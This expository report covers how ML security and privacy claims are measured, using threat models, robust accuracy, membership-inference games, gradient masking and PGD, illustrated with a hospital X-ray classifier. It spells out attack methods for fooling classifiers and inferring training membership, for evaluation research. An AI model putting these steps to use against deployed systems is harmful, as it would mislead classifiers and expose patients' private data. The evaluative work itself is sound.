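# Measurable threat models and reproducibility in machine learning security and privacy research

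## What the field studies and why its claims are hard to trust

Machine learning security and privacy research covers attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. Learned systems filter spam, flag malicious software, recognise faces and estimate medical risks, and each of these uses gives somebody a reason to attack them. A spammer wants the filter to pass a message, and someone else may want to find out whose medical records were used to train a model. Researchers were studying how to get spam past learned filters in 2004, and interest grew after 2013, when they found that tiny changes to an image could make an accurate neural network misclassify it.

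Many of the field's claims have not held up when re-examined. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that few defences had withstood attackers who knew about them, and that other researchers had quickly refuted most papers proposing defences. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security. That difficulty starts with how a model learns and how its developers usually test it.

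### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a category. A malware detector, for example, takes a program file, which software first turns into a list of numbers called features. It usually outputs a probability for each category, here "malicious" and "benign". The function's parameters are adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine which output it gives for each input.

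Training is the search for good parameter values. The developer collects files with known labels, the training data, and chooses a loss: a number that is large when the prediction is far from the label and small when it is close. A learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss,

(1/n) · Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h is the model, xᵢ is the i-th file, yᵢ its label and n the number of files. To find out which way to adjust, the algorithm computes a gradient, which is a list of slopes: for each parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter rises a little. Stepping against the gradient lowers the loss. The same calculation works on the input. Hold the parameters still, and the gradient with respect to the features shows which small changes to the file would raise the loss fastest. Many attacks use exactly this.

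The developer then measures accuracy on test data, which are labelled examples not used in training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SoK*, an early survey of the field, that this accuracy is weak evidence of how a model handles unusual inputs. Test accuracy estimates average performance, so a model can score close to 100% and still be badly wrong on rare inputs, which an attacker can search for. The test also assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as the training data, and an attacker has every reason to violate that assumption.

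*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), the written report of a keynote talk, gives the example of a medical insurer whose model sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If someone submits the records of a nearsighted patient, the model must still pick one of the three categories, and nothing in the system checks whether those categories make sense for this patient.

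### Two attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in the 2018 version of *SoK*, credit the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that changes too small for people to notice misled a wide range of models, including the best image classifiers of the time. Szegedy and colleagues framed the attack as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so attacks differ mainly in how they approximate the solution.

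The simplest approximation, which Goodfellow and colleagues called the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + b · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

One attack changes every pixel by the same amount b, in whichever direction raises the loss. The amount b is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, a model with close to the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4% of the images this attack produced. Another attack changed only 4% of a digit's pixels on average, though by larger amounts, and obtained the specific wrong label the attacker wanted 97% of the time. Which attack made the smaller change depends on whether one measures the number of pixels changed or the size of the change to each pixel.

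In membership inference, the attacker holds a record and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain illness, learning that a patient's record was included reveals that the patient has the illness. The attack works because models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on. Papernot and colleagues describe a method by Shokri and colleagues that needs only the model's outputs. The attacker repeatedly changes random inputs until the model assigns them to some class with high confidence. The resulting synthetic records are presumed to resemble the real training data, and the attacker uses them to train stand-ins for the model, called shadow models. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, the attacker can learn how confidence differs between those records and others.

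This report also occasionally discusses two other attacks. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In model extraction, the attacker recovers a model's parameters, or builds a working copy of the model, from its answers to queries.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows all the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Black-box access varies by service. Some services return a probability for every class, others return only the predicted label, and some limit the number of queries.

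Attackers can fool a model even when its parameters are hidden. They send inputs to the model, record the labels it returns and train a substitute on the pairs. Then they use the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples and send those to the original. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, which means inputs made to fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task. Papernot and colleagues report that such attacks made MetaMind, an online image-classification service, misclassify more than 84% of the altered inputs, and made a simpler model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96%. Hidden parameters can also leak, because an insider may copy them or a customer may extract them from a phone app.

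Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptography's response to this problem since 1883, holds that a defence should work even when the attacker knows its design. A cipher's key may be secret, but its designers must assume that everybody knows the algorithm. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and add that a defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

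A serious test of a defence therefore uses an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is a much weaker test, because their inventors tuned them against older defences and a new defence may stop them by accident.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A toy detector shows how such an accident happens. Suppose a malware detector uses one feature, a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs x as the probability that the file is malicious. It flags any file at 0.5 or above. A malicious file has x = 0.54, and the attacker may change x by at most b = 0.1. The attacker computes the slope of the output, finds that lowering x lowers the probability, and moves x to 0.48, so the detector no longer flags the file.

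Now the developer adds a "defence" that rounds the detector's output to 1 for any x of 0.5 or above and to 0 otherwise. The slope at 0.54 is now zero, as it is nearly everywhere. An attacker who follows the slope therefore leaves the file where it was, and the attack's measured success drops from 100% to zero. But the detector still passes exactly the same files as before, and an attacker who guesses at random between 0.44 and 0.64 evades it three times in ten.

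This is called gradient masking, and it has misled careful researchers. Papernot, McDaniel and co-authors proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one assigns. The second network is smoother, and the attacks they tried needed larger changes to fool it. Carlini and Wagner then found an attack that distillation does not stop, and the substitute-model attack also works against it. The 2018 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and others reports both failures.

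A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. One adversarial example within the budget proves a weakness, and anyone with the model can check it. A failed attack may mean that the defence is sound, or that the attack was weak or its code had a bug. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, including those nobody has thought of.

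The same asymmetry applies to the numbers that papers report. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. If a model classifies 1,000 images correctly and an attack fools it on 300 of them, its robust accuracy on those images is at most 70%. If another attack fools it on 200 of the rest, the upper bound falls to 50%. If ten more attacks all fail, the upper bound stays at 50%, and the true figure may still be zero. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) states this formally. Computing the worst-case damage exactly is intractable for most practical models, so researchers bound it instead. Attacks give a lower bound on the damage, and only a certificate, a proof that no attack within the stated limits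 can succeed on a given input, gives an upper bound.

More random testing does not show that a system can withstand an attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect, but an attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random.

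Privacy research has the same problem. A membership inference attack that correctly identifies training records proves that the model leaks, but when an attack does no better than guessing, a better one might still succeed. Papernot similarly points out that a model with a low measured level of memorisation may still have memorised some training records.

After spending months building a defence, a researcher must try as hard as possible to break it, and every mistake in the attack makes the defence look better. One warning sign is an attacker with more knowledge doing worse than one with less, which should never happen. Papernot shows a case in which an attack computed directly on a model trained on adversarial examples did less damage than examples carried over from a different model. When that happens, the direct attack is flawed, and a high score against it is not evidence of safety.

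### The call for a science of the subject

Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman surveyed the field in 2016 and found its work scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with no shared vocabulary. They called for a science of security and privacy in machine learning.

Because the field lacks a shared vocabulary, two groups can each report a success rate for a "white-box attack" and have measured different things. In the 2018 version of the survey, a white-box attacker has *some* information about the model or its training data, whereas Carlini and colleagues mean an attacker with complete knowledge. Some papers count an adversarial example only if the model classified the original input correctly, and others count any input whose label changes.

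The 2016 version includes a "no free lunch" theorem that the 2018 version drops. Let L be the lowest average loss that a given family of models can reach on ordinary data, and call an attack effective if it raises the loss by at least a, even for the model in the family that best resists it. If an effective attack occurs with probability q, no model in the family can have an expected loss below L + q·a. With L = 0.05, a = 0.40 and q = 0.1, the minimum is 0.09. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of an effective attack, and the 2016 version leaves open the harder question of when such attacks exist.

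Papernot and colleagues hoped instead for a theory of sensitivity that would describe how models depend on data. They wanted something comparable to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which states how many training examples are enough for a learner to come within a chosen margin of the best achievable error, with a chosen probability. If changing one training record changes the model noticeably, an attacker can use that difference for membership inference. If a slight change to an input changes the output a great deal, adversarial examples exist. Papernot and colleagues thought these two sensitivities were related, though they warned that the word has a different technical meaning in each case. They regarded the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data as central to both, and wrote that this gap was poorly understood for neural networks. The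 theory has not arrived. In *Position*, an assessment of the field's progress, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that researchers still struggle to explain fully why these vulnerabilities exist.

Papernot's keynote report applies Saltzer and Schroeder's ten principles for designing secure systems, published in 1975, to learned models. One of them, open design, is Kerckhoffs's principle. Fail-safe defaults would have a model withhold an answer when its confidence is low, though an attacker can adapt to the threshold. Economy of mechanism favours simple defences, and Papernot notes that plain training on adversarial examples, done carefully, can outperform many elaborate schemes. The report also cites cryptography as a precedent, because that field advanced quickly once its researchers had formally defined an attacker's goals and capabilities. Privacy already had such a definition in differential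 privacy, a proven limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's results. Security had only the informal goal that a model should do its task correctly and do nothing else.

One of the ten principles, "work factor", fits poorly with later practice. Under it, a designer compares the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has, so making attacks more demanding counts as progress. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject that reasoning for adversarial examples in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports attacks on seven defences. They argue that a model on which finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds is no more robust than one on which it takes one second. Both positions are defensible, because the first concerns how demanding an attack is and the second concerns whether an attack exists. A paper has to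 state which of these it claims to have improved.

### What "measurable" requires

A measurable claim therefore begins with a defined quantity, such as "accuracy on this test set when no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range", rather than a general phrase like "robust to attack". The defined quantity includes a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues connect threat models to falsifiability. Without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment would, since an attacker who may replace the whole image can defeat every classifier.

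The claim also needs to state how robustness was measured. Nobody can compute the worst case exactly, so every empirical robustness figure depends on the attack used and its settings. A reader who does not know them cannot tell whether a high figure reflects a strong model or a weak attack.

The figure also needs a baseline. For a defence, the natural baselines are the undefended model's accuracy under the same attack and the defended model's accuracy without an attack. For membership inference, the baseline is guessing, which is right half the time if half the candidate records are members. Baselines also expose broken experiments. An image classifier's accuracy should fall to chance as the perturbation budget grows very large, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably at fault.

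Finally, other people must be able to reproduce the result, which in practice means releasing the code and the trained model. Athalye and his co-authors spent five times as long rebuilding a batch of defences from conference papers as they did attacking them.

A well-defined quantity can still be irrelevant to real attacks. Real attackers do not limit themselves to changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is highly limited, but defend it because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, even though passing guarantees nothing. Rando and colleagues add that a decade of work has left even this small problem largely unsolved, and that large language models have made attacks harder to define and results harder to evaluate. They conclude that researchers who want scientific understanding should work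 on narrow, formal problems, since a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving vague ones. This argument gives a reason to expect failure on the large problems while the small ones remain unsolved, but it does not show that solving the small ones would help.

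## Writing a threat model that can be measured

A threat model can be measured if two teams who read it would run the same experiment. It has to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, the limits of those capabilities, and what counts as success. Changing any of these changes what "secure" means, because security is always relative to the attacker a system is designed to resist (Papernot et al., 2016).

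Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 20,000 chest X-rays, one per patient, to label new X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear". Each X-ray is a grid of 224 by 224 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. The hospital worries that a dishonest clinic might alter the X-rays of healthy patients so it can bill for treating pneumonia, and that an outsider might work out whose X-rays the hospital used for training.

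### The attacker's goal

An attacker who uses adversarial examples (evasion) may want any wrong label or a particular one. Counting any wrong label as a success covers more attackers and is useful for comparing models. However, the clinic gains only when "clear" becomes "pneumonia", so a count of all errors would not measure how often the clinic succeeds.

Privacy attackers have more varied goals. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) collects formal definitions of privacy attacks from peer-reviewed papers and sorts them into five goals. One is membership inference. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and tries to fill in the rest, and in reconstruction they try to recover whole training records. In property inference, they want a statistic about the training data, such as the proportion of women. In the fifth, which underlies differential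 privacy, the attacker chooses two training sets that differ in one record and tries to tell which one produced the model.

A defense against one of these attacks sometimes also protects against another. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) showed how to turn an attribute inference attack into a membership inference attack, so a proven limit on membership inference also limits attribute inference. Salem and colleagues worked through every ordered pair of the five goals and gave either a proof of this kind or a counterexample. The constant in these proofs matters because, if it is 0.01, a perfect attack on one goal guarantees only a 1% advantage on the other.

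Attribute inference also shows how a goal can be ambiguous. A model that has learned that smoking predicts lung disease helps an attacker guess who smokes, including people whose records the hospital never used for training. Yeom and colleagues take the attacker's success on training records and subtract the attacker's success on the general population, so such general knowledge counts as zero. Other researchers count it as a privacy loss. Salem and colleagues consider the question open and suggest choosing the definition based on whose privacy the model's owner wants to protect.

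### What the attacker knows

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to specify what an attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. That definition causes no problem in a study of evasion, but a membership inference attack tries to determine whether a record was in the training data, which this attacker already knows. Salem and colleagues use "white-box" to mean direct access to the model and its parameters, whereas NIST would call an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data "grey-box". A threat model should therefore state which of these the attacker knows: the architecture, parameters, training algorithm, defence and training data.

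White-box access allows the strongest attacks, so it provides the most demanding test. It is also realistic for a model that runs on customers' devices. Black-box access fits a model that the hospital keeps on its own servers.

The list should also include any data the attacker holds that resembles the training data. Most membership inference attacks assume the attacker has such data, for example to train shadow models. An employee of the hospital might have thousands of its X-rays, but an outsider probably would not.

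### Powers and budget

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs at the time of use. They may also be able to query the model or control the labels on the training data they tamper with. The dishonest clinic controls inputs, while the outsider can only send queries.

Each of the attacker's powers needs a limit. A limit on queries specifies what the service returns and how many queries it answers. Salem and colleagues show how to write this limit into the definition, with a counter that makes the service return nothing after the N-th query. Most published definitions put no limit on computing power. A result that holds without one is stronger, but Schwinn and colleagues include computational effort when describing an attacker because real attacks take resources.

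For evasion, the main limit is the perturbation budget b, which is meaningless without a measure of distance. Suppose two teams both set b = 8/255, or about 0.03. One team limits the largest change to any single pixel, while the other limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An X-ray here has 50,176 pixels, so changing every pixel by 8/255, as the first team allows, gives a Euclidean length of about 7, which is 224 times the second team's budget. Spread evenly, the second team's budget lets each pixel change by less than a twentieth of one grey level, where an ordinary image has 256 levels.

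### The worst case within the budget

With these choices made, the evasion threat model can be written as a formula. Schwinn and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the largest change in the model's output that any allowed input can cause:

worst change at x = max D(h(x), h(x′)), over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ b.

Here h is the model, d measures the distance between two inputs, and D measures the difference between two outputs. For a classifier, D can be 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. The worst change is then 1 if the attacker can flip the label of x within the budget, and 0 otherwise.

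This formula compares the model's outputs only with each other, so a useless classifier that labels every X-ray "clear" has a worst change of 0 everywhere. Robust accuracy avoids this problem by counting an input only if h(x′) equals the correct label y for every allowed x′, including x itself.

D is easy to define for labels but hard for text. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people disagree about which answers from a language model are harmful, and that many studies use a second language model to decide. Such judges are sometimes little better than guessing, and a company may update a proprietary one between two studies. The same attack can then get different success rates even if the model under test hasn't changed.

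### The membership game

For privacy, the usual pattern comes from cryptography. Researchers describe the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the experiment. In a version that Salem and colleagues give, the challenger does the following:

1. Draw n − 1 training records at random from the population.
2. Draw two more records, z₀ and z₁, from the same population.
3. Flip a fair coin. On heads, train the model on the n − 1 records plus z₀; on tails, train it on the n − 1 records plus z₁.
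4. Give the attacker the model and z₀, along with the training algorithm, n and the population's distribution.

The attacker then guesses whether the coin landed heads, which makes z₀ a member, or tails, which makes it a non-member. The two cases differ in no other way.

Yeom and colleagues introduced an equivalent game and defined the attacker's advantage as

advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate.

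The true positive rate is the share of members the attacker labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker labels as members. If a fair coin decides whether the target is a member, the advantage also equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1. An attacker who identifies 70% of members and mislabels 40% of non-members is right 65% of the time and has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, as does labeling everyone a member.

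The challenger in this game draws non-members from the whole population, so a "non-member" may by chance be identical to a training record. Some later games rule this out by drawing non-members only from records outside the training data, but Yeom and colleagues had already explained why that is a mistake. Suppose half of all images in the hospital's archive are the same scanner test pattern. A training set of 20,000 images will almost certainly contain it, so under the stricter rule it will almost never appear as a non-member. An attacker who answers "member" whenever they see the test pattern then has an advantage of about 0.5 without using the model.

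Yeom and colleagues used the game to connect leakage with overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Their simplest attacker calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. If the hospital's model is right on 99% of its training X-rays and 87% of new ones, those are the attacker's true and false positive rates, and the advantage is 0.12. In general, this attacker's advantage equals the gap in accuracy, so a classifier with a large gap always leaks. In experiments, the attack did almost as well as a recently published one that needed much more computation.

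A small gap between training and test accuracy does not show that a model is private. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training algorithm that secretly adds a scrambled copy of each training record, with a label computed from a secret key. An attacker with the key can test whether a record was in the training data by scrambling it in the same way, querying the model and checking the label. The attack worked on deep image classifiers with very little loss of model accuracy. It applies only under threat models that let the attacker control the training code.

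They also proved that if the training algorithm satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, no attacker in this game can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. This limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.7 it is about 1.01, which has no effect because the advantage can't exceed 1 anyway.

### Who picks the record

In the game above, the challenger picks the record z₀ at random, so the advantage is an average over patients. Salem and colleagues also describe games that fix the record in advance, which measure the risk to one individual, and games that let the attacker choose it, which measure the worst case.

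An attack's advantage against the same model can vary widely depending on how the patient is chosen. Suppose the advantage is 0.02 against 99% of the hospital's patients and 0.90 against the 1% who have an unusual implant. The average is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90, or about 0.03. The advantage is 0.02 against a named patient without an implant, and 0.90 if the attacker may choose the patient. The average suits a hospital that wants to describe the risk to its patients as a group. An auditor looking for the patients most at risk should let the attacker choose. In either case, the coin flip must come after the patient is chosen, because otherwise an attacker could know the answer in advance.

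Giving the attacker more knowledge also changes the quantity being measured. In strong membership inference, as Salem and colleagues call it, the attacker knows every training record except the one in question. If the attacker can also choose those records and the two candidates, the game becomes the one that underlies differential privacy. A low advantage in the original game does not imply a low advantage for these stronger attackers.

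The threat model also needs to define a "record." If the hospital had several X-rays per patient, the attacker might want to know whether any of a patient's images were in the training data. The attacker's task is easier with all of the patient's images. Treating those images as one record also matches privacy laws, which protect people rather than single images.

The last choice is how to score the guesses. The share of correct guesses is the most common score and the easiest to misread, because it depends on how hard the task was to begin with. If 90% of patients are non-smokers, an attacker who guesses smoking status correctly 92% of the time has learned little. Salem and colleagues correct for this by dividing the improvement over the baseline by the largest possible improvement, which here gives (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.2. Advantage can also mislead, because an attacker who identifies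 10% of members and never accuses a non-member has the same advantage, 0.10, as one who identifies 60% of members and wrongly accuses 50% of non-members. Only the first attacker can confidently identify any member, so many studies also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

### The hospital's two threat models

The hospital can now write both threat models in full. It has a test set of 2,000 X-rays, half of them clear. For the membership experiment, it started with a pool of 40,000 X-rays and trained on a random half.

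| Part | Evasion | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the classifier label a clear X-ray "pneumonia" | Tell whether a given X-ray was in the training data |
| Knowledge | Architecture, parameters, image processing and any defence, but no random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction | The X-ray and its correct label, the architecture, the training algorithm and 20,000 X-rays from the same hospital outside the pool, but no parameters |
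| Powers | Change pixels after the scan and before classification; no influence on training | Send images and read the probability of pneumonia; no influence on training |
| Budget | At most 8/255 per pixel, with all values between 0 and 1 | 1,000 queries per X-ray and 100 shadow models |
| Cases | The 1,000 clear X-rays in the test set | X-rays that the hospital draws at random from the pool |
| Success | The label becomes "pneumonia" | A correct guess of "member" or "non-member" |
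| Reported figure | Share of the 1,000 that the classifier labels correctly and no attack flips | Advantage, and true positive rate when the attacker wrongly accuses at most 1 non-member in 1,000 |
| Baseline | Accuracy on the same X-rays without an attack | Guessing, with an advantage of 0 |

A vague version of the first would be "the classifier resists small white-box perturbations". Suppose several teams test that claim and happen to use the same attack and budget. The model labels 1,800 of the 2,000 test X-rays correctly. The attack flips 540 of those labels to wrong ones, and it also flips 120 of the 200 wrong labels to correct ones. One team reports that 1,260 of the 2,000 X-rays remain correctly labeled, or 63%. Another divides the same 1,260 by the 1,800 that were correct before the attack and reports 70%. A third counts every X-ray whose label stayed the same, right or wrong, and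 reports 67%.

The hospital can't answer its question from any of these figures. Suppose 500 of the 540 harmful flips turned "clear" into "pneumonia", and the model had labelled 900 of the 1,000 clear X-rays correctly. Then 400 remain correct, so robust accuracy under the full threat model is at most 40%.

The vague version of the membership claim might be "attackers can hardly tell who was in the training data". A team that draws patients at random would measure an advantage of 0.03 and agree, while a team that lets the attacker choose the patients would measure 0.90 and disagree. A third team might take its non-members from another hospital. Its attacker could then succeed by recognising the other hospital's scanner, and the high score would not be evidence about the model.

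### The NIST taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2 is the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. The current edition (Vassilev et al., March 2025) classifies attacks by type of system (predictive or generative), stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the main goals are to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, and extract private information. Each kind of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.033 for membership inference. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the index page where these codes appear, so anyone citing a code should check it against the main text.

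Citing the taxonomy identifies the attack a study concerns but does not make its results comparable with those of other studies. All three teams that tested the hospital's vague evasion claim could correctly have cited NISTAML.022. The five headings do not specify the budget size, the distance measure, which records to use or how to count successes. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends on the application. They add that most defences in use are supported by experience rather than proof and may fail against new attacks.

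### Whether security claims can be tested at all

Some researchers doubt that security can be a science, even with carefully written threat models. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that people can observe a system being broken but cannot observe that it is secure, because it may be broken later. No evidence can therefore refute the claim "you must do X to be secure". A counterexample would be a secure system without X, and nobody can identify one. Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this does not refute the advice to use longer passwords, because someone may still guess his. One successful attack does refute the claim "doing X is enough".

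Herley thinks this imbalance makes useless precautions pile up, because new attacks can add precautions to the list but no observation can remove one. His partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a claim should hold and what evidence would count against it. The conditions have to be definite, because defenders of a claim about "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can always reply that the attackers so far were not motivated enough.

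A bounded threat model supplies definite conditions. For example, "Robust accuracy on these 1,000 X-rays is at least 40% when no pixel changes by more than 8/255" means that the limit on pixel changes is sufficient to keep accuracy at 40% or above. Anyone with the model can refute this claim by finding an attack within the limit that brings accuracy below 40%. "This defence raises robust accuracy from 40% to 55%" can also be refuted, but an attack on the defended model may show only that 55% was too high.

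Other claims are untestable or need different evidence. Years without fraud would not refute the claim that the hospital *needs* such a defence. To test whether the defence reduces fraud, the hospital would have to measure fraud separately. Herley accepts that a designer can check whether a system meets its stated goals, but an attacker can cause harm by doing something the goals do not cover. For instance, the clinic could submit another patient's X-ray without changing a pixel. Researchers also disagree about whether bounded threat models resemble real attacks closely enough to be useful.

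Assumptions about the attacker also differ in whether evidence can disprove them. A leak would disprove the hospital's assumption that outsiders cannot obtain the model's parameters, but no number of years without a leak would disprove the assumption that they can. White-box testing relies on the second kind of assumption. It can still support a claim that a defence suffices, because a defence that withstands an attacker who has the parameters also withstands one who does not. Concluding from a white-box attack that everybody must adopt a countermeasure calls for more caution.

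Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, extend the argument to proofs. A proof concerns a mathematical object, and only observation can show whether a real system matches it. They describe an attack on a version of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, that researchers had proved secure. The proof ignored differences in how real software reports errors, which attackers could use to extract small amounts of secret text. A certificate for the hospital's classifier has the same limit. It covers the function h and the budget b, but only observing the clinic can show whether it keeps to that budget. Herley and van Oorschot still value proofs because a proof limits the doubt to its assumptions.

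Herley and van Oorschot reject the view that security is too unusual for scientific methods because attackers adapt, technology keeps changing and the field has no lasting laws. They reply that pathogens evolve too, and that most of biology manages without laws like those of physics. Their reply is convincing for claims inside a fixed threat model, since a perturbation limit of 8/255 will mean the same thing next year. It is less convincing for predictions about which attacks people will use next year, which a hospital also needs when deciding what to buy.

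Their criticism of attack papers also applies to machine learning. Showing that an attack is possible teaches little unless someone had reason to believe it was impossible, and authors often don't state the belief they are testing. A defence published with a precise threat model gives later attack papers a specific claim to refute. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) similarly argues, drawing on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and even mathematical theorems do.

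Getting researchers to write such claims down is hard. Herley and van Oorschot cite a security workshop whose organisers spent three years asking authors to state their hypotheses explicitly. This had almost no effect, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop without papers.

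## Measuring robustness to adversarial examples

For its evasion threat model, the hospital wants to know its classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of clear X-rays the classifier will label correctly however the clinic alters them within the budget. Nobody can try every permitted change to 50,176 pixels, so researchers run the strongest attack they can and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. They first measure accuracy without an attack, then fix the distance measure and the budget, then choose an attack and its settings, and finally run the attack and count.

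### Clean accuracy, norm and budget

The first measure is accuracy on unaltered inputs, or clean accuracy, because a defence can gain robustness but make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a small loss of clean accuracy may be too much if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. Some defences refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious. Their developers should plot how many ordinary inputs the defence rejects at each threshold, because a single figure depends on the threshold they picked.

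The distance measure, or norm, is usually either the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞, or the Euclidean length of the whole change, written ℓ2. The most widely used image collections are CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the usual budgets as 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. These conventions make results comparable, but a study that claims to model a real attacker still has to justify its budget.

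A researcher can also search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, without fixing a budget, and report the median size of those changes. Sorting the images by size of change then gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas an attack with a fixed budget has to run again for each budget.

### Why small changes add up

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a model receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and picks a label by whether the total score is above zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by b and raises each input that has a negative weight by b. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the score falls by

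b · Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) · 3,072 · 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

An image with a score of 0.9 therefore changes label, although no input has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise is a weak test because random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin flip decides the direction for each input, the score typically moves by b · 0.01 · √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times less than under the adversarial change.

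For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst case in one step, because it changes each input feature as much as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it slightly farther away. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

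### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Under the ℓ∞ norm it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point near the image x, by adding a random number between −b and b to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input.
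3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step a in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Push any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label is wrong or the steps run out.
6. If the label is still right, restart from another random point.

In symbols, with y as the correct label and P as the projection, each step is

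xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + a · sign(gradient of loss(h(xₜ), y) with respect to xₜ)).

With b = 8/255, a pixel with an original value of 0.500 may lie between 0.469 and 0.531. If a = 2/255 (about 0.008), the random start puts the pixel at 0.520, and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.528 and then to 0.536, which the projection cuts back to 0.531. A pixel that starts at 0.990 can never go above 1. The name includes "descent" because optimisation software usually minimises, and raising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

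The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. Twenty steps of 0.1/255 move a pixel by at most 2/255, so such an attack explores only a small part of a budget of 8/255. Carlini and colleagues found that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite one defence that took a million. They add that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also suggest using at least ten random starting points.

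An attack's success depends on its loss function as much as on its steps. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a network scores two classes 12 and 10, which converts to a probability of 88% for the first. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change the label it gives to any input, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the scores are now 1,200 and 1,000, and the probability of the second class is about e⁻²⁰⁰, too small for the 32-bit numbers most software uses. The computer rounds it to zero, so the gradient becomes zero and the attack makes no progress. Defensive distillation had much the same effect. An attacker can avoid the problem by using the gap between the raw scores as the loss.

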